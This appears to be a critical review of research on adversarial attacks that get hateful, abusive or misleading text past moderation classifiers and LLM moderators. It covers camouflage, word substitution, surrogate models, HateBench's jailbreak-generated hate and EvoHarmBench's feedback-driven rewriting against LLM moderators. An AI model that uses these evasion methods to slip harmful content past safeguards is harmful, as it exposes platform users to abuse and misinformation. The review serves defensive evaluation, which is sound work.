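| Pythia, OLID | Ordinary | 0.719 | 0.60 (16%) | 0.64 (11%) |
| | 25% dynamic | 0.737 | 0.64 (13%) | 0.66 (10%) |
| BERT, Constraint | Ordinary | 0.968 | 0.76 (21%) | 0.88 (9%) |
| | 50% static | 0.960 | 0.92 (4%) | 0.92 (4%) |
| | 100% static | 0.944 | 0.92 (3%) | 0.87 (8%) |
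| mBART, Constraint | Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.71 (26%) | 0.87 (9%) |
| | 50% static | 0.954 | 0.93 (3%) | 0.89 (7%) |
| Pythia, Constraint | Ordinary | 0.938 | 0.79 (16%) | 0.87 (7%) |
| | 75% dynamic | 0.896 | 0.86 (4%) | 0.86 (4%) |

Training on camouflaged text helped most on Constraint. BERT trained with half its texts camouflaged lost less than one point on clean text and gained about 16 points on the hardest camouflage. mBART lost 0.3 points on clean text and gained about 22 on the hardest camouflage. The improvement was much smaller on OLID, where BERT gained at most about 5 points. The mBART version that lost the smallest share of its score to camouflage (100% dynamic) scored lower than the ordinary mBART in every column.

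That last case shows the weakness of judging robustness by percentage loss. A version that scores poorly on ordinary text has less to lose, so a small loss can make it look robust. The abstract's claim that camouflage training reduced BERT's average loss on OLID to 5% has the same problem. Only the version trained on 100% dynamic camouflage averaged 5%. It scored 0.753 on clean text and about 0.68 on the hardest camouflage, where it barely beat the ordinary BERT. The 75% dynamic version had a 6% average loss but scored higher on both clean text and the hardest camouflage.

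The abstract says that camouflage training limited Pythia's average loss on OLID to 7% and occasionally raised performance above the original model's, but no single version did both. The two versions that beat the original model on clean tweets lost 10% and 11% on average, while the versions with a 7% loss scored 0.675 or less on clean tweets, compared with 0.719 for the original.

Eight of the ten camouflage-trained versions of BERT scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on unaltered OLID tweets. The researchers take results like these as a sign that robustness need not reduce performance. But the largest gain was 1.8 points, and the margin of error on accuracy alone is about 2.7 points for a classifier that is right on 80% of 860 tweets. The ordinary BERT was also not a strong starting point, since its score of 0.778 would have placed around 24th among 104 teams in the original competition.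 The winner used the same version of BERT and scored 0.829, according to Zampieri and colleagues. A better-tuned ordinary BERT might not have gained anything from camouflage training. This is hard to rule out from the paper, because the caption of the table cited for the training settings describes a different task, named-entity recognition.

### The results with AugLy

Pyleetspeak altered both the training texts and the test texts for the camouflage-trained models. Testing them with AugLy checks whether they learned to read disguised words in general or only pyleetspeak's disguises, and the gains there are mostly smaller. With 50% static training, mBART's performance loss on Constraint fell from 26% to 3% on the hardest pyleetspeak camouflage, but only from 9% to 7% with AugLy.

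BERT trained entirely on static camouflage is a clearer case. It lost 3% of its score on the hardest Constraint camouflage, compared with 21% for the ordinary BERT, but its loss with AugLy was almost the same, at 8% compared with 9%. Its clean score was also lower, so its estimated AugLy score was slightly worse than the ordinary BERT's. On OLID, five of the ten camouflage-trained mBART versions lost a larger share of their score to AugLy than the ordinary mBART did, and one lost twice as large a share. On Constraint, none of the camouflage-trained Pythia versions had a higher estimated AugLy score than the ordinary Pythia.

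One exception is BERT with 50% static training, whose AugLy loss on Constraint fell from 9% to 4%, and nearly every BERT version improved to some extent. So some of the benefit of the training did carry over to another program. But a platform that chose a defence by its results on pyleetspeak would often choose the wrong version, or overestimate the benefit of the right one.

The size of an AugLy loss also depends on the settings, which Huertas-García and colleagues do not give. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) used the same library on the DynaHate data, with settings drawn at random from a wide range. A hate-speech classifier's score fell from 80 to 51 when AugLy inserted punctuation, a relative loss of 37% and several times larger than any in the AugLy column above. The two results do not conflict, because the model, data and mix of alterations were all different. However, the camouflage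 study's losses of 7% to 11% came from a single, unknown choice of settings, so they do not measure how much damage AugLy can do.

### Static or dynamic?

The tables in Huertas-García and colleagues' paper don't support their conclusion that dynamic camouflage consistently gave better resilience. If we leave out the versions trained on 100% camouflage, two of which failed completely, 24 pairs differ only in whether the camouflage was static or dynamic. The static version had the smaller average loss in ten pairs and the dynamic version in six, with eight ties. On unaltered text, the static version scored higher in 13 pairs and the dynamic version in 11. Pythia seemed to benefit from dynamic training, which gave it the higher score on unaltered text in six of eight pairs, but mBART showed the opposite pattern.

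The results for mBART on Constraint can't be used to compare 100% static with 100% dynamic training, because the two rows are identical in every column, including a clean score of 0.9140. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match on all nine figures, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

### Models that always give the same answer

The two models that failed completely were BERT trained on 100% static camouflage for OLID (macro-F1 0.4189) and Pythia trained on 100% dynamic camouflage for Constraint (0.3436). The paper's tables show dashes instead of their losses. The researchers report a drop in performance and recommend mixing camouflaged and original texts, but the scores allow a more precise diagnosis.

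Suppose a classifier gives every text the same answer, and that answer is right for a share p of the texts. Its precision for that class is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Its F1 for the other class is 0. Averaging the two gives

macro-F1 = p / (1 + p)

For a classifier that always predicts "not offensive" on OLID's test set, p is 620/860, or 0.7209. Its macro-F1 is 0.7209/1.7209, or 0.4189, which matches BERT's score to four decimal places. Zampieri and colleagues list this strategy as a competition baseline, with a rounded score of 0.42.

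Constraint's test set has 1,120 real and 1,020 false items. Always answering "real" gives a proportion correct, p, of 1,120/2,140, or 0.5234, and a macro-F1 of 0.5234 / 1.5234, or 0.3436, which also matches Pythia's score exactly. Always answering "false" would have given a macro-F1 of 0.3228. Both models had almost certainly stopped distinguishing between texts and were giving every text the more common label in the data.

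The formula also works backwards, since p = macro-F1 / (1 − macro-F1). BERT's macro-F1 of 0.4189 implies that 72% of the test tweets were harmless. The paper states that both datasets are balanced, but a one-answer classifier would then have scored 0.3333. The statement is therefore wrong for OLID's test set as well as its training tweets, though close to right for Constraint.

A third model, Pythia trained on 100% static camouflage, came close to the same failure, though it isn't marked as one. It scored 0.4309 on OLID. A classifier that correctly flagged three offensive tweets and nothing else would score 0.432, so this model probably flagged only a handful. Its reported losses are 1% at every level and 0% with AugLy, the smallest of any Pythia version on OLID. Camouflage can hardly lower the score of a classifier that gives almost every tweet the same label. A reader who compared only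 the losses would choose this model as the most robust. This is a good reason to calculate, before looking at any results, what a classifier would score on the test set by giving every input the same answer.

Training only on camouflaged text does not always cause a collapse. BERT scored 0.944 on Constraint after 100% static training, and mBART scored 0.684 on OLID. The paper reports only one run of each version, so the collapses could come from the training mix or from bad runs. Repeating each run a few times from different random starting points would distinguish between the two explanations.

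### Is misinformation detection more fragile?

BERT's largest loss was 21% on Constraint and 14% on OLID, which suggests that camouflage harms misinformation detection more. But BERT also had less useful performance to lose on OLID, where it started only 0.36 above the one-answer score, compared with 0.62 on Constraint. The table shows the loss from the hardest camouflage as a share of this margin.

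| Model | OLID | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 30% | 33% |
| mBART | 32% | 41% |
| Pythia | 38% | 25% |

On this scale, BERT lost about the same amount on both tasks, mBART lost more on misinformation, and Pythia lost more on offensive language. In the AugLy results, ordinary BERT and Pythia lost slightly more on OLID, and mBART lost slightly more on Constraint. The results don't consistently show that one task is more fragile than the other.

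Even a consistent gap would be hard to attribute to the task, because the study has only one dataset for each, and Constraint is unusually easy. Patwa and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.933 on it with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, using only word frequencies and no punctuation. Pythia, with 410 million parameters, did barely better. Word choice evidently helps a lot in telling real news from false on this dataset, where "cases", "tests" and "total" are among the most frequent words in the real news and "trump" and "video" in the false. A program that disguises keywords removes those cues. Fact-checking against evidence, or a set of posts about many subjects, might give quite different losses.

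### Whether people could read the texts

Huertas-García and colleagues did not ask people to read their altered texts, which matters because a post can't insult or mislead anyone if nobody can read it. Their sample of heavy Level 3 camouflage is a news item about a medical official, with apostrophes in nearly every word and symbols in place of many letters. A patient reader can decipher it, but someone scrolling through a feed probably would not bother.

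This gap is common. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, write that researchers usually rely on intuition about how much alteration a reader can tolerate. They collected human ratings of visually altered text and trained models that predict whether an input is legible, with an F1 of up to 0.91. A tester could use such a model to discard unreadable texts, then ask people to check a sample of the rest. Filtering would not necessarily make the attack look weaker, because Seth and colleagues found that the legible alterations in their collection lowered the performance of language models more than the best-known attacks did.

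Until someone measures readability, the Level 1 results are the most useful part of the camouflage study. The disguises at that level are simple substitutions that most people can read, yet the heavy version still lowered the ordinary classifiers' scores by 6% to 20%.

### What a fixed disguise leaves out

The program never queried the classifiers. It chose keywords without knowing which words a classifier relied on, and it made one attempt per text. It therefore resembles an author who uses the same few tricks on every post more than one who checks whether a post was blocked and tries again. This makes the losses a poor guide to what an adaptive attack could do. The good results of the camouflage-trained versions are even weaker evidence, because an attacker who found that leetspeak no longer worked would switch to something else.

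All three models are also small by current standards, and the study did not include an LLM moderator. Its percentages apply to the kind of classifier that platforms have used widely, trained on public data and tested against a known camouflage program. The design is easy to reuse on newer models, provided that the tester camouflages only the texts an author would want to hide, reports recall for that class, and keeps at least one camouflage program out of the training data.

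## Attacks that adapt to offensive-language classifiers

The camouflage program applied fixed rules without using any classifier's output. Other researchers have given their attackers more help, ranging from a good guess about which word to disguise to a written explanation of every refusal. Attacks generally succeed more often with more help, but the success rates below were measured with different texts, classifiers and scores, so they are not directly comparable.

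### Spaces, punctuation and "love"

The earliest tests used tricks anyone could apply by hand. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini and colleagues (2017) lowered Perspective's toxicity scores by misspelling abusive words or putting punctuation between their letters. In *All You Need Is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added or removed spaces and inserted the word "love". Their most successful trick removed every space and then added "love", which would turn "You are a turnip" into "Youareaturnip love". A classifier that works on whole words then receives one unknown word and one typical of friendly posts.

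Rusert and colleagues later repeated the spacing tricks on OLID's offensive test tweets. The table shows the percentage of those tweets that each classifier labeled offensive.

| Change to the tweet | OffensEval 2019 winner (BERT) | Runner-up (BERT) | Ensemble of older networks | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 69 | 66 | 68 |
| Space after every character | 67 | 61 | 15 | 66 |
| All spaces removed | 67 | 61 | 0 | 34 |
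| "love" added | 61 | 55 | 58 | 67 |
| Spaces removed, "love" added | 61 | 55 | 2 | 30 |

The results depended mainly on preprocessing. Both BERT classifiers split run-together words before classifying a tweet, and removing spaces alone lowered neither one's score by more than 8 points. The ensemble had no such step and caught nothing when the spaces were removed. When Rusert and colleagues added word splitting to the ensemble, it caught 33% of the tweets altered by the combined attack, up from 2%. That is still only half of its original 66%, so their claim that such attacks are easy to defend against is overstated.

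The claim fits look-alike letters better. VIPER, a program that replaces letters with similar-looking characters, lowered recall by an average of 37 points. A preprocessing step that replaced each unusual character with the plain letter named in its official Unicode description cut the loss to 7 points. These older tricks are still useful for checking that a classifier cleans up its input, but passing this check is no evidence that it can withstand a change of words.

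### One well-chosen word

Huertas-García and colleagues found that disguising more words hurt classifiers' performance more, but disguising most of a post may also make it hard for people to read. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) therefore measured the effect of disguising a single word. They showed three people 100 hateful statements and asked them to rank the three words in each that a hateful author would most want to disguise. A word earned 0.5 points each time someone ranked it first, 0.33 for second and 0.17 for third. The program then disguised only the highest-scoring word in each test post.

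Aggarwal and Zesch compared this choice with disguising every word of more than three letters, a random word, a word from general lists of hateful terms, or the word that mattered most to an LSTM, an older type of neural network. They repeated the comparison with 12 disguises, 12 kinds of classifier and four datasets.

Disguising every word did the most damage, but Aggarwal and Zesch discount that result as unrealistic because such posts are so hard to read. Disguising a random word had little effect. Disguising the word that people chose did almost as much damage as disguising the one that mattered most to the LSTM, so a writer can make a good guess about which word to disguise without access to the classifier. Tests therefore overstate the danger if they alter every word and understate it if they alter words at random.

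Disguising words by inserting characters, as in "t-u-r-n-i-p", generally did more harm than leaving letters out. Alternating capitals did almost no harm because most of the classifiers converted text to lower case.

All 100 of the study's statements came from one collection of tweets, which was also one of the four test datasets, so the dictionary may suit that collection best. Only 6% of the collection's 24,783 posts are hateful, which leaves about 150 hateful posts in the tenth used for testing. Aggarwal and Zesch call the use of the LSTM's words white-box, but the LSTM was only a surrogate for the other types of classifier. An attack that used each classifier's own weights might have been more effective.

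### Texts prepared on a surrogate

Rusert and colleagues' attack program tested its changes on a surrogate classifier. It used the usual word-by-word search and tried up to 20 replacements for each word it chose, starting with the most similar. It took the replacements from a word embedding, a table of vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together.

One embedding was ordinary, trained on two billion tweets. Rusert and colleagues trained the other further on the 8.5 million deleted tweets described earlier, hoping to capture the spellings and slang of people who evade moderation. Across the 59 offensive words they checked, the first replacement that Perspective accepted was on average 11th in the ordinary embedding's list and third in the specialised one's.

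The table shows how many percentage points each classifier lost on OLID when the program used the specialised embedding.

| Surrogate | OffensEval winner | Runner-up | Ensemble | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval winner | – | 46 | 30 | 31 |
| Runner-up | 39 | – | 30 | 26 |
| Ensemble | 18 | 29 | – | 23 |
| Perspective | 22 | 37 | 28 | – |

Across both embeddings and two ways of choosing words, the losses ranged from 11 to 46 points, and half of the attacks caused losses of at least 24 points. A fifth classifier, the plain word list, also lost recall, but it was weaker before the attacks. On SOLID, every attack caused a loss of at least 33 points.

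These losses are drops in recall, though Rusert and colleagues call them drops in accuracy, because every scored tweet is offensive. The attack cut the number of tweets the runner-up caught from about 166 of 240 to about 55, a 46-point loss. This figure doesn't measure how many harmless tweets the classifier flagged, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% before and after the attack and appear perfectly robust.

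The abstract's claim that attacks reduced accuracy by more than 50% refers to relative losses. The runner-up's fall from 69% to 23% is a relative loss of 67%. On OLID, only the two BERT classifiers ever lost more than half their recall.

The largest losses occurred when one BERT classifier served as the surrogate for the other. Both were trained on the same OLID tweets, so this is an easy case for the attacker. Perspective's losses of 23 to 31 points are a better guide to what a platform with its own training data might see. Similar designs can differ greatly in robustness. The runner-up lost 37 points on average, compared with 26 for the winner. Rusert and colleagues suggest that the runner-up lost more because it discarded common words such as "the" and "is", which removed some of the context.

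The specialised embedding gave the attacker information about its targets, because Rusert and colleagues had used most of the tested classifiers to decide which deleted tweets to keep. Using it raised the winner's average loss from 22 to 26 points, left the runner-up's unchanged and slightly reduced the others'. An off-the-shelf embedding therefore worked nearly as well, which makes the attack easier to copy than its design suggests.

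Crowdworkers judged that 62% of 50 altered tweets kept their full meaning. The tweets were sampled from altered SOLID tweets whether or not they had got past a classifier, so the figure does not measure how often successful evasions kept their full meaning. Some replacements were good, such as "unbelievable" for "insane", while others were nonsense, such as "walked" for "shut". If weakening an insult helps a tweet get past a classifier, successful evasions will have kept their meaning less often than the sampled tweets did.

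### HateBench: hundreds of queries for one text

An attacker who can query the target directly does much better. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models and then altered by attack programs. They asked six models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups, both normally and with jailbreak prompts, instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. After discarding refusals, they had 7,838 texts and labelled 3,641 of them hateful.

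TweetHate, an open classifier trained on tweets, had the highest macro-F1 of the eight detectors on unaltered text, at 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852 and Perspective 0.821. Perspective did much worse on text from GPT-4 (0.621) than on text from GPT-3.5 (0.878), partly because it wrongly flagged harmless text. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly. OLID counts any profanity as offensive, so many of those flags would have been correct under its definition.

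Shen and colleagues tested attacks on three detectors, using 120 hateful texts: Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's service. The strongest attack program was TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. Its success rate against Perspective was 0.966, the figure highlighted in the abstract. Its rates were slightly higher against OpenAI's service (0.974) and TweetHate (0.975).

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Both OpenAI columns use the original 120 texts.

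| Attack | Perspective, original study | Perspective, repeated | Perspective, new texts | OpenAI, older model | OpenAI, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 78.2 | 77.3 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 71.1 |
| TextBugger (misspellings and new words) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 77.2 |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 84.2 | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| TextFooler (similar words) | 96.6 | 96.6 | 88.3 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
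| TextFooler, keeping the group's name | 85.2 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 95.5 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 82.4 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 93.9 | 92.0 |

Using the same texts, Becker and colleagues got results close to the originals, and TextFooler remained the strongest attack on all three detectors. They also confirmed that detectors do much worse on posts written by people. On a human-written dataset, TweetHate had an F1 of 0.66, the newer OpenAI model 0.52 and Perspective 0.48. HateBench's attack rates therefore apply to texts that the detectors classified relatively well before anyone altered them.

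#### Were the original rates too high?

Becker and colleagues then drew a new random sample of 120 texts from the same dataset. The success rates against Perspective and TweetHate fell by 6.2 points on average, and they concluded that the original study had slightly overestimated the danger. They attribute the gap partly to how Shen and colleagues selected their texts. A text needed a score of only 0.055 from OpenAI's older model to enter the sample, but the threshold for flagging a text in the attacks was 0.37. The model therefore failed to flag six of the 120 texts even before any program altered them.

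This flaw affects too few texts to explain the gap. If the six always got past Perspective and the other 114 did so 85% of the time, the six would raise the overall rate by less than one point. The selection may have been uneven in other ways, since 83% of the original texts came from jailbroken models when a random draw should have given about 95%.

Chance is another possible cause, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. At a success rate of 85%, a sample of 120 texts has a margin of error of about 6 points. Their significance test gave a p-value of 0.0012, but it treated 12 results as independent even though all the attacks in each sample used the same 120 texts. The fairest conclusion is that 97% was probably somewhat high for Perspective, but that the weakness is real.

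Becker and colleagues also built a newer dataset with three more language models, and TextFooler succeeded on at least 91% of the texts they attacked from it. OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no hateful text in their tests, even with the jailbreak prompts. The results therefore show only that detectors remain vulnerable to hate written by older or smaller models.

#### OpenAI's newer moderation model

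Becker and colleagues describe an improvement of about 5 points from OpenAI's older moderation model to its newer one. That figure averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so it counts TextFooler's higher success rate against the newer model as an improvement. The average attack success rate fell by 4.2 points.

The most informative result is for the version of TextFooler that keeps the name of the targeted group. Ordinary TextFooler can succeed by replacing that name, after which the text may no longer be hate speech and the detector may be right to accept it. With the name protected, the success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%, so the newer model seems more robust, though most attacks still succeeded. Becker and colleagues used a fixed version from September 2024, so their results don't show how OpenAI's later policy-reading models would perform.

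#### What the successes were worth

The researchers checked only ten successful texts for each attack and detector. Apart from paraphrases, at least seven of each ten were still as hateful as the originals. Only three of the ten paraphrases that got past Perspective were as hateful, which would reduce the 84.9% success rate to a confirmed rate of about 25%. For DeepWordBug against the newer OpenAI model, eight of the ten were as hateful, which would reduce the rate from 71.1% to about 57%. With ten texts, the margin of error on that 80% share is about 25 percentage points, so the true confirmed rate could easily be below half, although Becker and colleagues infer that most hateful content can evade detection with simple changes.

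TextFooler needed an average of 322 queries per text against Perspective, which takes more than five minutes at the free limit of one request a second. The attack is practical against a public moderation service, but not for someone who has to submit real posts to a platform that accepts at most 100 a day.

Shen and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who trains a surrogate model on the target's outputs, prepares each text using the surrogate, and submits it to the target once. In the reproduction, the surrogates matched their targets' outputs 92 to 95% of the time, but only 20 to 60% of the original 120 texts evaded the targets. The evasion rate was 22 to 27% for the newer OpenAI model. One likely reason is that the finished texts often score close to the surrogate's threshold, where a small difference between the two models can change the classification.

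Training a surrogate also requires queries to the target. Collecting the target's outputs for all 7,282 training and test texts takes about as many queries as 23 direct TextFooler attacks on Perspective. The approach suits someone who plans to post in bulk and can accept many failures.

### Twelve rounds against LLM moderators

EvoHarmBench gives the attacker fewer attempts than HateBench but much better feedback. Jian and colleagues divided their 5,002 Chinese posts into 229 groups of similar posts, with at most 25 in each. For each group, a language model rewrites the posts, following written instructions for disguising them. The moderator blocks or accepts each rewritten post and explains its decision, and a judge model scores how much of the harmful meaning survives. Another model then revises the instructions based on the failures. The program keeps a revision only if it improves the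 group's average score, and it repeats the process for twelve rounds.

The table shows results for seven leading LLM moderators. The last two columns use ASR@Readable, which counts posts that pass the moderator and, according to the judge, keep their harmful intent.

| Moderator | All posts, missed before rewriting | All posts, after twelve rounds | Abusive posts, after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
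| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The average for the 1,001 abusive posts is 62.5%, the lowest of the five categories. The overall average of 80.3% does not represent offensive language, because four-fifths of the posts are pornography, gambling, spam or advertising. Of the seven moderators, GPT-5.5 did best on abuse but worst on gambling and fraud, at 97.7%, so a moderator's overall score is a poor measure of how well it handles abuse.

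Abuse may be harder to disguise because its wording matters more. An advertisement still works if readers can recover a telephone number from a strange story, but an insult has to be recognisable as one. This explanation cannot be confirmed from the scores, because a low ASR@Readable can mean either that the moderator caught the posts or that the rewriting destroyed their meaning, and Jian and colleagues do not report the two separately for abuse.

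#### The starting posts

Every post in the collection had already escaped a platform's moderation, so it is harder to classify than a random sample of abuse. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the 38.4% of posts missed before rewriting does not estimate how much abuse an LLM moderator would miss in ordinary use. Jian and colleagues do not break this baseline down by category, so it is unclear how much the twelve rounds raised the miss rate for abusive posts.

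The collection contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The test's prompts discourage blocking by telling the moderator to let a post through when the evidence is insufficient. A stricter prompt would probably catch more of the rewritten posts, but the test cannot measure how many harmless posts it would also block.

#### One attempt or twelve?

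Jian and colleagues attribute the rise from 38.4% to 80.3% to repeated rewriting, but the 38.4% is for posts that had not been rewritten for the test. The 42-point difference therefore combines the effect of having a language model rewrite a post once with the effect of revising it in response to feedback. They report that success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker would not need all twelve rounds.

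Their transfer test separates the two effects better. They took 1,000 posts rewritten against one moderator and submitted them once to another. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, 14 to 21 points above the second moderator's miss rate before rewriting. When the program adapted directly to the same three moderators, the gain was 36 to 41 points. About half of that gain seems to come from disguises that work on several moderators, and the rest from learning the weaknesses of a particular one. A platform could make its moderator's weaknesses harder to learn by not explaining its refusals.

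#### The attacking model and the judge

The results also depend heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp partly because it was less likely to refuse. When they replaced it with Qwen3-32B, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.0% to 39.9% on all posts and from 48.3% to 24.0% on abusive posts. With GPT-5.5, the rates fell to 12.3% and 1.2%. GPT-5.5 usually refused, issued a warning or wrote something harmless, so its low rates don't show what an equally capable model without those safeguards could do.

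These experiments changed the judge along with the rewriter, so a stricter judge could explain some of the fall. The judge also has access to the original post, which ordinary readers don't see. The program's initial instructions require only that a person who knows the original can see the connection. A pass mark of 0.5 equals 3 on the judge's five-point scale, and for advertisements a 3 means recovering the contact details takes considerable reasoning. Someone scrolling through comments may not make that effort. A better check would show people only the rewritten post and ask them what it means.

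OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since this test, so 46.8% may not be the current limit for abusive content. Newer models may be better at inferring disguised meanings as moderators, and also at inventing disguises as attackers. Resubmitting the old rewritten posts to a newer moderator would be an easy first check, but a good result would show only that it resists attacks designed for other moderators. A fair comparison would require running all twelve rounds against the new moderator.

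### Hostility that is only implied

Most of these attacks disguise hostile words. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) study what they call soft hate speech, which contains no hostile words but uses seemingly reasonable arguments to lead readers to blame or exclude a group. Their term "hard hate speech" covers irony and coded insults as well as open slurs and threats. The examples below are invented.

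| Version | Text | What the moderator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Ruritanians are thieves. Throw them out." | Recognise the attack |
| Disguised | "Rur1tanians are th1eves. Thr0w them out." | Recognise the same words despite the spelling |
| Implied | "A town must protect its shops. Thefts have doubled since the Ruritanians came." | Work out the conclusion that the author leaves unsaid |

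Su and colleagues used hateful posts from public datasets to produce 4,745 texts, aimed at 28 groups, that imply a hostile conclusion without stating it. A language model first extracted the conclusion from a post, such as "Ruritanians should be expelled". The program then looked for a premise that would support it, such as "Ruritanians harm the town", and split that premise into a widely shared value and a claim about the group. The finished text contains only the value and the claim.

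To choose between possible arguments, the program favoured those that gave strong support for little mental effort. It estimated the support that one statement gives another as

support = probability of entailment × (1 − probability of contradiction)

If a model estimates a 0.8 probability that the premise implies the conclusion and a 0.1 probability that it contradicts the conclusion, the support is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.72. The estimated effort rises when the wording is hard to predict or the statements repeat each other.

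Fine-tuned classifiers, general language models and specialised safety models all detected fewer of the implied versions than of the open ones. Part of this drop comes from the design, because the program kept only steps that passed an external safety filter, so the collection favours texts that at least one automated system had already accepted. Detection improved when Su and colleagues supplied the hidden steps of the argument. This suggests that the models had trouble with the inference, although a step such as "Ruritanians harm the town" is also more openly hostile than the text it explains.

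An implied version may not be an adversarial example, because an adversarial example must have the same correct label as the original text. Su and colleagues describe their texts as complying with platform policies on the surface. If a policy bans only slurs, threats and open calls for exclusion, a moderator that accepts the third text in the table is applying the policy correctly, and the remedy is to change the policy. If the policy bans any argument for excluding a group, accepting the text is an error, but correcting the spelling will not fix it.

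Some attacks mix disguised and implied offensive text. EvoHarmBench's program can use swapped characters or metaphors, so its success rate does not show which of them defeated the moderator. Reporting results for disguised and implied texts separately would make the cause clearer. The implied texts also need harmless counterparts, such as a police notice that gives the same theft figures and mentions a Ruritanian shopkeeper among the victims. Without these, a moderator that learned to flag every mention of Ruritanians near the word "theft" would look like an improvement.

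## Attacks that adapt to misinformation classifiers

Researchers first tested misinformation classifiers by changing text by hand. Przybyła and colleagues trace these tests to Zhou and colleagues' *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The FEVER 2.0 contest of the same year also relied on people to devise attacks, with some participants building fact-checking systems and others writing claims to break them. Only three of the attackers' entries were valid, and they concentrated on known difficulties such as arithmetic, vague statements and reasoning about time. For instance, "The town library opened before the mayor was born" requires a system to find and compare two dates.

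The FEVER 2.0 attackers wrote and labelled their claims from scratch. Because these claims had no original versions for comparison, wrong answers showed that the claims were hard, but could not show that rewording had changed the system's answers.

When Jin and colleagues introduced the attack program TextFooler in 2020, they tested it on classifiers for topics, sentiment and fake news, and found the fake-news classifier significantly harder to fool than the others. This has not held up as a general rule. In the BODEGA tests, TextFooler changed the classifier's answer on 77% of hyperpartisan news articles, averaged over four classifiers. Those tests used different articles and classifiers, so the earlier finding may apply only to the data that Jin and colleagues used.

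### Eight attack programs on four tasks

Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA because almost every earlier study used its own dataset, classifier and attack. They tested eight attack programs on each of the four tasks against four classifiers: a BiLSTM (a small recurrent network), BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, an open language model from Google. They ran each combination in targeted and untargeted versions, for a total of 256 experiments.

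Five of the programs appeared in tests in earlier sections. Of the other three, BAE uses BERT to insert words as well as replace them. Genetic keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most promising ones, while SememePSO moves a swarm of altered texts step by step towards better versions.

The table gives BODEGA scores, which combine success in changing the classifier's answer with similarity to the original text. The average number of queries per text is in brackets. All figures are for untargeted attacks, averaged over the four classifiers.

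| Program | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 (910) | 0.46 (76) | 0.57 (153) | 0.25 (860) |
| Genetic | 0.38 (1,741) | 0.49 (887) | 0.52 (846) | 0.24 (2,605) |
| PWWS | 0.37 (2,052) | 0.46 (132) | 0.48 (226) | 0.21 (1,107) |
| TextFooler | 0.34 (793) | 0.41 (62) | 0.46 (110) | 0.18 (654) |
| SememePSO | 0.19 (309) | 0.41 (100) | 0.44 (145) | 0.12 (330) |
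| BAE | 0.36 (589) | 0.14 (33) | 0.35 (79) | 0.10 (311) |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 (391) | 0.20 (27) | 0.26 (54) | 0.13 (236) |
| SCPN | 0.00 (12) | 0.11 (12) | 0.07 (12) | 0.01 (11) |

BERT-ATTACK had the highest score on three of the four tasks. It changed 90% of the answers on hyperpartisan news and 83% on fact-checking. Genetic scored slightly higher on propaganda sentences, but it needed almost twelve times as many queries. TextFooler came close on that task with only 62 queries, so it more realistically represents an attacker with few attempts.

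BAE and BERT-ATTACK both get their replacement words from BERT, yet BAE changed 21% of the answers on propaganda and BERT-ATTACK changed 72%. A classifier that resists one attack may therefore fail against another with a similar design.

DeepWordBug's changes were the least visible, altering less than 1% of the characters in an average news article. It changed the classifier's answer on 33% of the articles and 31% of the fact-checking texts. The paper's discussion reports lower success rates of 25% and 26%, but those figures are DeepWordBug's BODEGA scores.

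### Length and redundancy

Propaganda sentences average 24 words, fact-checking texts 41, rumour threads 320 and news articles 709. A longer text gives an attacker more words to change, and most of it can stay as it was. But the attack program has to find the few words that affect the classifier's decision, which is why BERT-ATTACK needed twelve times as many queries for an article as for a propaganda sentence.

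Rumour threads had the lowest scores, while news articles, which are twice as long, had some of the highest. Length doesn't explain this difference, and Przybyła and colleagues suggest that redundancy does. A partisan article repeats its message and keeps up its tone, so changing one sentence leaves the message intact. In one successful attack, a program changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in an article celebrating a Syrian army victory, and the rest of the text still celebrated it. Replies in a rumour thread tend to drift off the subject without repeating the rumour, so one altered word in the opening post can change the meaning of the whole thread. The replies may also give the classifier further signs of credibility, so the attacker would have to make more changes.

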